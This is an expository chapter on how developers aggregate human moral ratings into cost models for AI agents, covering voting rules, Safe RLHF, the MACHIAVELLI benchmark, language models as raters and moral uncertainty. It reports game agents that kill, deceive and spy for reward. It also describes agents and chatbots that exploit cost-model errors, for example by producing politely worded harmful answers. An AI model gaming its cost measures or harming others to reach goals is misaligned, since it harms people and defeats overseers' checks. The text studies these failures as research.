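Training a model on paired comparisons applies an aggregation rule, even if the developers never chose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results on this. The central theorem concerns the Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into scores. The best-fitting scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count if the training data give the true share of people on each side of every pair, the developer samples all the options equally often, and the model can give each option any score.

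The proof is short. Let W(X) be the share of raters who judge act X worse than another act, averaged over all the acts, with X's comparison with itself counted as a tie. For any number t, let

f(t) = the average over all acts Z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − s_Z))),

where s_Z is the score of act Z. Setting the slope of the training error to zero shows that the best-fitting scores satisfy

f(s_X) = W(X)

for every act X. Since f(t) always increases with t, an act that raters judge worse more often must have a higher score.

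In the email case, 75 per cent of raters judge reporting worse than silence and 30 per cent judge it worse than confronting, so W for reporting is (75 + 30 + 50) / 3, or about 52 per cent. W is 65 per cent for confronting and 33 per cent for silence. If silence has a score of 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.82 for reporting and 1.42 for confronting. These scores reproduce the averages but not the individual comparisons. For example, they imply that about 70 per cent of raters judge reporting worse than silence, but 75 per cent do.

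The Borda result is older than AI training, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated it for human feedback and compared it with training on numerical ratings. Fitting a model to ratings by minimising the squared errors recovers the mean. The form of the question can therefore determine what the AI does. The company's AI reports the employee if the company asks people for scores and fits them in this way, but says nothing if the company asks the same people which act is worse and fits a Bradley–Terry model.

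Many developers also replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice before training. The training data then no longer show whether the majority was 51 or 99 per cent. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the email case, both rules put silence first, reporting second and confronting last, but they can disagree in other cases.

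The theorem also assumes that the model can give every option its own score. Real cost models calculate scores from features that many acts share, so changing one score changes others. With some sets of features, a model can give X a higher cost than Y even though every rater judges Y worse, an error Borda never makes. This can happen because training fits all the comparisons together, and the best overall fit may get this pair wrong in order to fit others better.

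### Lost intensity

If Group C gave silence a 46 instead of 100, its ranking, the Borda points and the Bradley–Terry scores would all stay the same, but the mean cost of silence would fall from 35.5 to 22. Paired comparisons with one answer per rater would give the same results in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This makes its answers slightly better for most users, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

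Theorists measure this loss as distortion, the ratio of the highest average benefit people could have got to the average benefit they get from the rule's choice, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for raters whose choices follow a Bradley–Terry model and whose benefits lie between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on η (eta), which measures how reliably people choose the option that is better for them. When η is large, the worst-case distortion is at least about η for the Borda winner, and no rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee less than about η / 2. If η is 20, the best option could be roughly 20 times as good as the one Borda picks, and about 10 times as good as the one picked by even the best such rule. These are worst cases, and the loss on ordinary data may be much smaller.

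More information from each rater helps. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of raters there are and how common each type is. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Near-duplicate options

Suppose a school's AI discovers that a pupil has cheated. It can warn him, tell his teacher or tell his parents. Out of 100 raters, 55 rank these acts from least to most wrong as warn, teacher, parents. Another 30 rank them teacher, parents, warn, and 15 rank them parents, warn, teacher. Warning him gets 55 × 2 + 15 × 1 = 125 Borda points, telling the teacher gets 55 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 115, and telling the parents gets 60.

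Now suppose the developer splits telling the parents into two options, by letter and by email, and the raters don't care which. Warning gains 55 points, from the raters who prefer it to telling the parents, and reaches 180. Telling the teacher gains 85 and reaches 200. The AI now tells the teacher, because the developer listed a losing option twice. Majority voting would still choose the warning, because most raters prefer it to each of the other options.

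Conitzer and colleagues point out that Borda is badly affected by clones, or near-duplicate options. This matters for language models because they easily produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formal test, which standard preference learning fails: adding an option very similar to an existing one should barely change the scores.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each option by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. If telling the parents by letter and telling them by email each get half weight, warning the pupil returns to 125 points and telling the teacher to 115. The correction requires someone to choose a measure of similarity. A programmer may see a letter and an email as the same act, but a pupil whose father reads all the family's email would not.

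### Which compromises people endorse

Another way to choose a rule is to ask people which one they prefer. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) showed American adults three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit, and asked them to choose the best compromise. One proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101, while another might save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Levine and colleagues' contractualist proposal, described earlier, also multiplies gains.

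In the main set of cases where the sum and the product favoured different proposals, most people chose the one with the larger product.

| Charts shown | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| Areas, which represent the sum | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes, which represent the product | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The remaining answers went to the third proposal. The preference for the product was strongest among people who saw only the chart designed to represent the sum, so the charts did not cause it by pointing towards the product. But when the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of participants without charts chose it, hardly better than the one in three expected from guessing. People also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to the rule that maximises the smallest gain.

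Applying the product to ethical costs requires turning them into benefits. If the benefit is 101 minus the cost, so that no benefit falls below 1, the email case gives

report: 71^0.45 × 51^0.30 × 96^0.25 ≈ 69

confront: 56^0.45 × 56^0.30 × 56^0.25 = 56

stay silent: 91^0.45 × 81^0.30 × 1^0.25 ≈ 28.

Reporting gets the best score, and silence scores poorly because Group C's benefit from it is only 1. This penalty would be smaller if the cost scale had a higher maximum.

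It is also unclear how far the participants' preference applies to moral judgments. They were dividing money, time and years of life among groups, so an uneven proposal treated someone unfairly. Group C may not receive anything from the AI's decision. Its score reflects its view that silence is wrong, and dividing influence fairly between moral opinions may not lead to the right act.

The choice between the sum and the product often makes no difference. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules gave different results in about 1.5 per cent of 98,694 everyday dilemmas in one dataset, and in 0.7 per cent of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine. An AI that makes millions of decisions would still face many cases where the choice of rule matters.

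### Effects on a trained model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the handling of disagreement between raters changes a model's behaviour. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses, using five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters scored the same response differently in about 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement.

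| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

In this experiment, the rule for combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using the majority's rating, while models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

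The amount of training data may explain some of the differences. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses, so using one rating per response discards about two thirds of the ratings. Keeping only unanimous ratings would leave roughly 260 responses. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The gap between averaging and majority voting is therefore the best evidence that majority voting discards useful information.

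Ali and colleagues also merged points on the five-point scale to imitate three-point and two-point scales. The toxicity score changed by −0.242 with the original ratings, −0.225 with the three-point version and −0.198 with the two-point version. Everyone had answered on the five-point scale, so the comparison measures the effect of discarding detail, not how people would answer a shorter question. The two-point version also omitted neutral answers, so it had less data.

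All these results measure toxicity as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. Reducing toxicity is a sensible goal, but a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model represents its raters better. If 70 per cent of raters find a joke harmless, a model that never tells it may get a lower toxicity score while following the view of the other 30 per cent.

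### Keeping more than one score

A developer can also give the AI more than one number for each act. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a distribution of scores. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which goal each rater had used. The predicted scores were more spread out when the two goals conflicted. When the researchers lowered the ratings of answers with a wide spread, the model became much less likely to prefer answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

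An agent could treat ethical costs with similar caution by adding some or all of the ratings' standard deviation to their mean. In the email case, the standard deviation is about 17 for reporting, 0 for confronting and 37 for silence. Adding half of it gives costs of about 38, 45 and 54, so the AI reports the employee. Adding all of it gives 46, 45 and 73, so the AI confronts him. This method takes the raters' disagreement into account, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give it.

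Another option is to keep several complete sets of scores. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group raters by their demographics or answers and train a model for each group, and others that look for a small set of models whose combined choices match the population's. A chatbot can then show the user several answers or use the set of scores that suits her best. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that different groups could sometimes have different AIs, just as a group of diners who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. These approaches don't work in the email case, because the company either receives a report or doesn't, and the same decision affects the employee and his colleagues.

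The AI could also choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or lottery would beat it in an average majority vote. If an option wins every pairwise vote, as silence does in the email case, it gets a probability of 1. If three options beat one another in a cycle by equal majorities, each gets a probability of one third. Halpern and colleagues report that this rule achieves the best possible worst-case distortion, about η / 2. A lottery is more natural for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times than for an AI deciding whether one man should lose his job. It also doesn't give the AI any costs to weigh against its task.

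### Raters who exaggerate

Every rule so far assumes that people give their honest scores. Suppose Group A knows that the company will use the mean. If it raises its score for reporting from 30 to 43, the mean for reporting rises to 35.6, just above the 35.5 for silence, and Group A gets the result it wants. A developer could hardly detect such a small change. If Group C responds by lowering its score for reporting from 5 to 0, Group A can raise its score to 50 and win again.

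Conitzer and colleagues explain that the median removes this temptation when a rater only wants one act's score to be as close as possible to her own. If her honest score is above the median, raising it changes nothing, and lowering it can only push the median away from her view. But raters may care more about which act the AI chooses. Suppose one rater gives the first act a 40 and the second a 45, while two other raters give the first act 10 and 60 and the second 30 and 38. The medians are 40 and 38, so the AI chooses the second act, which has the lower cost. If she changes her 40 to 0, the first act's median falls to 10 and the AI chooses that act, which she prefers. Voting theorists have proved that every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards dishonesty.

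Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences when a model learns from paired comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show using results from voting theory. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that cautiously estimates how much each rater would value a model's behaviour and then uses the median. The most a rater can gain by lying falls roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as many comparisons would about halve it. The paper also finds an inherent trade-off between discouraging lies and serving the raters well. This trade-off arises in the email case because the median ignores a score of 100 whether it is exaggerated or sincere.

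Paid crowdworkers usually have little reason to exaggerate, but employees rating the AI that reads their messages have good reason to. Raters find it harder to manipulate the result if they don't know how others will answer or which rule the developer will use, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance. Keeping the rule secret would also prevent the developer from using the safeguard described earlier, which is to publish the rule before she collects any ratings.

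Exaggeration may not always make the result worse. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that strategic voting is beneficial when judged by total welfare. This is plausible when a voting rule ignores how strongly people feel and those who care most are also the most willing to vote strategically. It is less convincing for a mean of ethical costs, which already reflects strength of feeling. Exaggeration then gives extra influence to the raters most willing to lie.

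## Predicting scores for acts nobody rated

Rules for combining ratings work only for acts that people have rated. The company's AI may have scores for reporting a falsified inspection but none for reporting an affair, a forged sick note or a colleague's plan to join a competitor, and it could find messages about any of these next week. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi learned from 1.75 million judgments, mostly from educated crowdworkers in the United States. Even that many judgments cover only a small part of what people do. Developers therefore train a cost model on rated acts to predict the scores that raters would give to other acts.

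### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues built a cost model into Safe RLHF, their 2023 method for making a language model more helpful without making it more harmful. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers also compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harm separately. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A crowdworker who could only pick the better answer would have to weigh helpfulness against harm herself, and her choice alone would not reveal how she had weighed them.

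Crowdworkers also agreed somewhat more often when asked separate questions. Their agreement rate was 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model gives each answer a number C. For a pair in which crowdworkers judged answer X more harmful than answer Y, training tries to reduce the loss

−ln σ(C(X) − C(Y)) − ln σ(s_X · C(X)) − ln σ(s_Y · C(Y)),

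where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term comes from the Bradley–Terry model and depends only on the gap between the two costs. The other terms make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Suppose X is harmful and Y is safe. Costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of about 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.49. Costs of 5 and 2 have the same gap, but the loss rises to about 2.2 because Y is now on the wrong side of zero.

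Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a predicted cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the answers more helpful.

A set of answers can meet a limit on average cost even if one of them is disastrous. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one, a recipe for poison, has a cost of 99, the average is zero. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that navigate simulated spaces, and measures it by averaging only the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example above, the worst 1 per cent of answers has an average cost of 99.

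Later methods have changed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee, missing from Safe RLHF, that the trained model probably meets the limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's whole spread of costs with a reference model's, to make high-cost answers less likely. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

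All these limits apply to predicted costs, so they are only as good as the predictions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that Safe RLHF's cost model can give a safe answer a positive cost just because it is slightly more harmful than another safe answer. The model also flags harmless answers that contain sensitive words and misses harmful ones that avoid them. The paper proposes training the cost model on safe and harmful labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried something similar, using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. The two papers used different data and training methods, so their results don't settle which kind of label is better.

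### What MACHIAVELLI measures

An agent needs predicted costs for its actions as well as its answers. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, has labels for the actions in 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. Pan and colleagues, who released it in 2023, measured three kinds of misconduct. Power-seeking is the sum of an agent's physical, economic and social influence and its influence on other characters' wellbeing. Ethical violations are the scenes in which the agent lies, steals, kills or breaks some other rule. Disutility is the number of scenes in which it makes other characters worse off.

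Pan and colleagues had a language model label the scenes and reported that it did better than human annotators when both were compared with labels that combined several experts' annotations. This is good evidence that the model can apply the experts' definitions, but most of those definitions concern what happened ("Does the player kill another character?"), not how wrong it was. A scene with a white lie and a scene with a murder each add one violation to the total.

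Like agents trained only for reward, GPT-4 misbehaved. According to *AI Deception* (2023), the original experiments found that it faced a sharp trade-off between reaching its goals and behaving ethically.

In 2025 Mujtaba and colleagues tried to improve such agents without retraining them. They trained a classifier for each kind of misconduct, then mixed its predictions with the agent's preferences whenever the agent chose an action. The table shows results from ten games, with misconduct scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

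| Agent | Game points (% of maximum) | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained only for reward | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Penalised for predicted harm during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Half steered by a classifier | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Fully steered by a classifier | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

Each agent was steered away from one kind of misconduct. Full steering worked well against killing, but the agents scored no more points than chance. The older method of penalising harm during training kept 93 per cent of the points and achieved most of the overall reduction in violations. Steering is therefore better suited to suppressing one behaviour, or to changing an agent that is too expensive to retrain, than to improving agents' behaviour in general.

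Classifier errors account for some of the remaining misconduct. The fairness classifier was right only 67 per cent of the time. Full steering with it reduced unfair acts from 172 to 90, while steering with the true labels reduced them to 23. The killing classifier caught 94 per cent of killings, but killings are so rare that its scores imply only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved a killing. Reducing one kind of misconduct can also increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is an alternative to violence in the games.

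### Asking a language model instead of people

A developer could skip the cost model and ask an existing language model to rate each act. This is cheap, and the ratings don't suffer from fatigue. The model often gives the majority's answer, but it may do so for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the human majority while giving different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. For example, suppose people condemn a broken promise because it was a promise, and a model condemns it because someone got hurt. Their verdicts would differ on a broken promise that hurt no one.

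A small change in wording can expose this kind of difference. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a test with 30 moral scenarios and slightly altered versions. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for himself, and −0.32 to someone who pays them off before buying food for his children. The model rated the two 3.70 and 3.81.

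Models can also respond to details that raters would never see. For *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) held 12,000 short conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user mentioned one of 20 professions, discussed its work in neutral terms, then asked how wrong one of ten acts was on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers ran each combination of model, profession and act 30 times.

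The user's profession affected the ratings of all ten acts in both models. For breaking the law, the average ratings for the most harshly and most mildly rated professions differed by 36.2 points in GPT-4.1-mini and 21.7 in Gemini. Debt collectors and repossession agents got harsher ratings than average, and community organisers got milder ones. When the user was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing. In the email case, the mean costs of reporting and silence differ by less than six points, so an effect of this size could easily change the AI's decision.

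Fourie and colleagues also report that profession explained 73 per cent of the variation in GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of deception. That figure can be high even when the ratings barely change, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has little variation from other sources. Both models are small and do not reason before answering, so stronger models may give steadier ratings. A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking for ratings in a fresh conversation that contains nothing about the user. The conversation would also need to exclude other irrelevant material, since *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that unrelated negative text made models choose rule-breaking actions more often and judge other people more harshly.

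### Mixing moral value with other kinds of value

Cho and colleagues had people and language models rate the morality and grammar of the same 68 sentences. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated in people (0.05) but clearly correlated in several open models, including Qwen2.5 7B (0.46) and Gemma 3 27B (0.40). Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors.

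The closed models did not confuse moral value with grammar, but some confused it with economic value. In another set of sentences, each act took place near an unrelated object, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch, and the models rated economic value. The moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.46 in GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 in Qwen2.5 7B. Cho and colleagues corrected the confusion in the models where they manipulated the internal activity that represents morality, which suggests that moral value was causing it.

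The distortion ran mostly in one direction. In three models whose grammar ratings were affected by morality, the moral ratings still had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with people's. This is reassuring if a model is used only to estimate ethical costs, but an agent also needs to estimate an act's task value. Suppose a deal has a task value of 50 and an ethical cost of 20. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it should score 30. If the deal's immorality also lowers the model's estimate of its task value to 35, the deal scores 15, because the agent has counted part of the ethical cost twice.

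### Confidence where people are divided

Group ratings show how divided people are, and a model that replaces human raters should preserve that information. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tests this by asking a model about the same act 100 times and comparing its share of "acceptable" answers with the share among people. If 60 out of 100 people find an act acceptable and the model says "acceptable" every time, it matches the majority but overstates the share by 40 percentage points.

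Models tend to be too decisive. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that large models have roughly the same preferences as Moral Machine players, but in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in organ allocation, where models can look well aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly 32 open models favoured one option over the other in Moral Machine dilemmas. Human players strongly preferred saving more people but had no firm preference between swerving and staying on course. Most models were about equally confident in both kinds of dilemma, and confidence varied more between models than between moral questions. So a developer can't use a model's confidence to find the questions people disagree on.

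The researchers then used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections a model uses to process text. With a dropout rate of 10 per cent, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the players' preferences. Kwon and colleagues see this as a reason to reduce models' confidence in hard moral cases. But the models' average uncertainty about a single dilemma hardly changed. Their answers depended more on the dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show that the models became less certain where people are uncertain.

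A model can also describe a choice as hard and then make it as if it were easy. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of trade-offs, running each model 15 times. In one tragic trade-off, a chief executive can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. The models rated such choices about twice as difficult as choosing between a sacred value and money, but they picked the same option in 52 of 60 trials, whereas people tend to split about evenly. The order of the options may partly explain this, because the models also chose option 1 over option 2 by 26 to 3 in routine trade-offs where no moral value was at stake.

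Sixty runs of one model are not equivalent to 60 raters, because the runs all share the same training. If that training gave the model an unusual weighting of worker safety, every run may repeat it, and the results will look like a consensus.

A model's answers also depend on which question the developer asks. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports a test of six models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. The models nearly always answered that reporting the crime was right, but when asked whether people report it, they answered yes much less often if the witness was close to the criminal. Their answers about what they would do themselves were nearer to their answers about what is right. A developer who wants to predict raters' moral judgments should check a model's answers about what is right, or about what people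 do, against real ratings before accepting them, since the raters may consider loyalty to a brother a good reason to stay silent.

Language models are therefore most useful as raters where people mostly agree, which is also where a developer needs the least help. For contested acts, she can use them to draft cases or suggest which ones people should rate, but their scores are a poor substitute for those of human raters.

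### Prediction error and moral error

Better prediction would solve only part of the problem. If an act has a right score, the total error in a predicted cost has two parts:

predicted cost − right cost = (predicted cost − raters' cost) + (raters' cost − right cost).

The first bracket is prediction error and the second is moral error. Suppose a care home's AI must decide whether to strap a confused resident into his chair. Raters who have never seen this done give it an average cost of 15, but the right cost is 60. A model that predicts 15 has no prediction error, but its score is still 45 points too low. A model that predicts 40 is closer to the right cost, but it would do worse when tested against the raters. Being closer here is no reason to prefer the second model, because its next mistake could just as easily go the other way.

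More ratings from the same people reduce only the first bracket. Developers usually test a cost model on ratings they kept out of training, but this test can't detect moral error because those ratings have the same faults as the training ratings.

A cost model can also spread a fault in the ratings to new cases. In the earlier example, raters gave a higher cost to reporting a manager than to reporting a cleaner. If the developer corrects those two scores by hand but leaves similar ratings in the training data, the model may still learn to give higher costs to acts against people of higher rank. It could then score reporting a surgeon above reporting a porter, though nobody rated either act. The developer therefore has to correct the training data as well, and should test the finished model for the same prejudice.

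### How optimisation finds the mistakes

An agent that looks for acts with low predicted costs will tend to find acts whose costs the model has underestimated. Suppose it can choose among 100 plans, and raters would give every one of them a cost of 50. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 25 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 11. Searching more plans makes the chosen plan look more ethical, even though raters would still give it a cost of 50.

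If the plans' true costs differ, searching does some good. Suppose they also have a standard deviation of 10 around an average of 50. The plan with the lowest prediction out of 100 will have a predicted cost of about 15 and a true cost of about 32. That is much better than an average plan, though still about twice the cost in the agent's records.

A limit on predicted cost has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 profitable plans all have a true cost of 60, and the limit is 30. With the same errors, the model has about a 1 in 740 chance of wrongly passing each plan, but a 74 per cent chance of passing at least one. An agent that searches for profit will choose a plan that gets through. Lowering the limit to 20 cuts the chance that any plan passes to about 3 per cent, but it also rules out acts whose true cost is between 20 and 30. If the agent can search 100,000 such plans, the chance rises to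 96 per cent even with the lower limit.

Real errors are often worse than these because they follow patterns that an agent can learn. If a cost model relies on sensitive words, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports, training a chatbot against it may reward harmful answers that are politely worded. This can happen without the chatbot intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever gets a low predicted cost.

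Rating new cases as the agent changes can help. Dai and colleagues collected fresh answers and labels in each of their three rounds, and from the second round researchers also searched for prompts that still made the language model give harmful answers. The share of test answers that the cost model put on the correct side of zero fell from 95.62 per cent in the first round to 84.54 per cent in the second, probably because the new cases were harder.

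A developer can check for this problem by asking people to rate a random sample of acts and a sample of acts the agent chose. If the model predicts an average cost of 20 for both samples, but people's ratings average 21 for the random acts and 45 for the chosen ones, the agent has been choosing acts whose costs the model underestimates.

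## Choosing an act when the right scoring is unknown

If a developer thinks that one group of raters in the email case may be right and the others wrong, she can treat the three groups' scores as rival scorings, but she then needs a credence in each. Suppose she assigns 0.45 to Group A's scoring, 0.30 to Group B's and 0.25 to Group C's. These figures are the groups' shares of the raters, so she has to explain why the size of a group should determine her credence in its scoring.

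### Turning shares into credences

The share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. Suppose that either silence or reporting is the less wrong act, that the developer starts with no opinion, and that each of 100 raters is independently right 60 per cent of the time. If 75 of them prefer silence and 25 prefer reporting, the odds that silence is less wrong are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(75 − 25) = 1.5^50,

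or about 640 million to 1. Her credence in silence should be almost 1, not 0.75. If each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same votes make silence almost certainly the worse act. And if the 75 all took their view from one newspaper columnist and the 25 took theirs from another, she has really heard two opinions, one on each side, and has little reason to move from 0.5.

The split can still be evidence. If two friends add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals, each should become less sure of her own. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue similarly in *Moral Uncertainty* that when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree about a hard moral question, each should allow a reasonable chance that the others are right. They add that people are generally overconfident, and cite research in which people who claimed to be 98 per cent certain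 were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. This is a good argument against giving Group C's scoring a credence of zero, but it doesn't show that the credence should be 0.25. It should perhaps be higher if Group C's members know more about industrial accidents, and lower if they all work for the same safety campaign.

Shares are easier to justify as the right numbers when the aim is fairness. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) combines two lines of research that are rarely discussed together. One starts from a person's own uncertainty about morality, and the other from the fact that other people will inevitably reach different conclusions. For someone concerned with that disagreement, 0.45 can be the amount of say that Group A's members deserve, whether or not they are right.

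The two readings lead to different numbers once the developer learns something new. If she finds a contradiction in Group B's reasoning, her credence in its scoring should fall, but its members may still deserve 30 per cent of the say. If the company hires more people who think like Group B, the group's claim to a say grows, although its argument is no stronger. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines credence as the extent to which a society advocates a moral theory. This is a share rather than a degree of belief, and it suits the paper's aim of building agents that the public will accept.

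### Following the most credible scoring

The simplest rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", is to act on whichever scoring has the highest credence. In the email case this is Group A's, so the AI stays silent. The rule does not require comparing one scoring's numbers with another's.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on how the developer counts scorings. Suppose half of Group A's raters gave confronting the employee a 44 and the other half gave it a 46, and Group B split in the same way. If she counts each half as a separate scoring, the credences become 0.225, 0.225, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25. Group C's scoring is now the most credible and the AI reports the employee, although three quarters of her credence still favours silence. Newberry and Ord make the same point in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) about someone who has 90 per cent credence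 in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so egoism is that person's favourite theory.

She can avoid this by choosing the act that is most likely to be the least wrong. Silence has the lowest cost in both Group A's and Group B's scoring, so its chance of being the least wrong act is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, however she divides the groups. But this rule, like following the favourite theory, ignores how much worse one act is than another. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine someone with 51 per cent credence that one act is slightly better than another and 49 per cent credence that it is enormously worse. Under both rules, that person should choose the first act.

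MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which ignoring the stakes looks reckless. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. If Susan gives the whole vial to the woman, the woman will live with a welfare of 50 and the chimpanzee will die. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee will live with a welfare of 100 and the woman will die. If she splits the drug, both will live, each with a welfare of 49. Susan is 50% confident that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and 50% confident that it has the same value as humans' welfare.

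| Choice | Value if only the woman counts | Value if both count | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so it cannot be the best act. It is still the sensible choice, because each of the other options carries a 50 per cent risk of a serious wrong. Jill's choice of drug A in the earlier case has the same structure, except that her doubt was about medicine.

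### The expected cost rule

The expected cost rule weights each scoring's cost for an act by the credence in that scoring, so it accounts for both credences and stakes. In the email case the sums are the same as for the mean rating, 29.75 for reporting, 45 for confronting and 35.5 for silence, so the AI reports the employee. But the justification is now that a one in four chance of doing something terrible can outweigh a three in four chance of doing something moderately bad.

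The philosophical version is called maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an act. MacAskill and colleagues make it their default rule when each theory measures how much better one act is than another and these differences can be compared across theories. The main argument for the rule is that it treats moral doubt the way the standard theory of rational choice treats doubt about facts.

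The choice to report depends on a credence that the developer can't measure very precisely. Let c be her credence in Group C's scoring, and divide the rest between A and B in the ratio 3 to 2. The expected costs are then

report: (1 − c)(0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50) + 5c = 38(1 − c) + 5c

stay silent: (1 − c)(0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20) + 100c = 14(1 − c) + 100c.

They are equal when 24(1 − c) = 95c, so c = 24/119, or about 20 per cent. The AI therefore reports the employee at a credence of 25 per cent but not at 19 per cent. A developer who took the 25 per cent from a headcount has no good reason to think it is accurate to within five percentage points.

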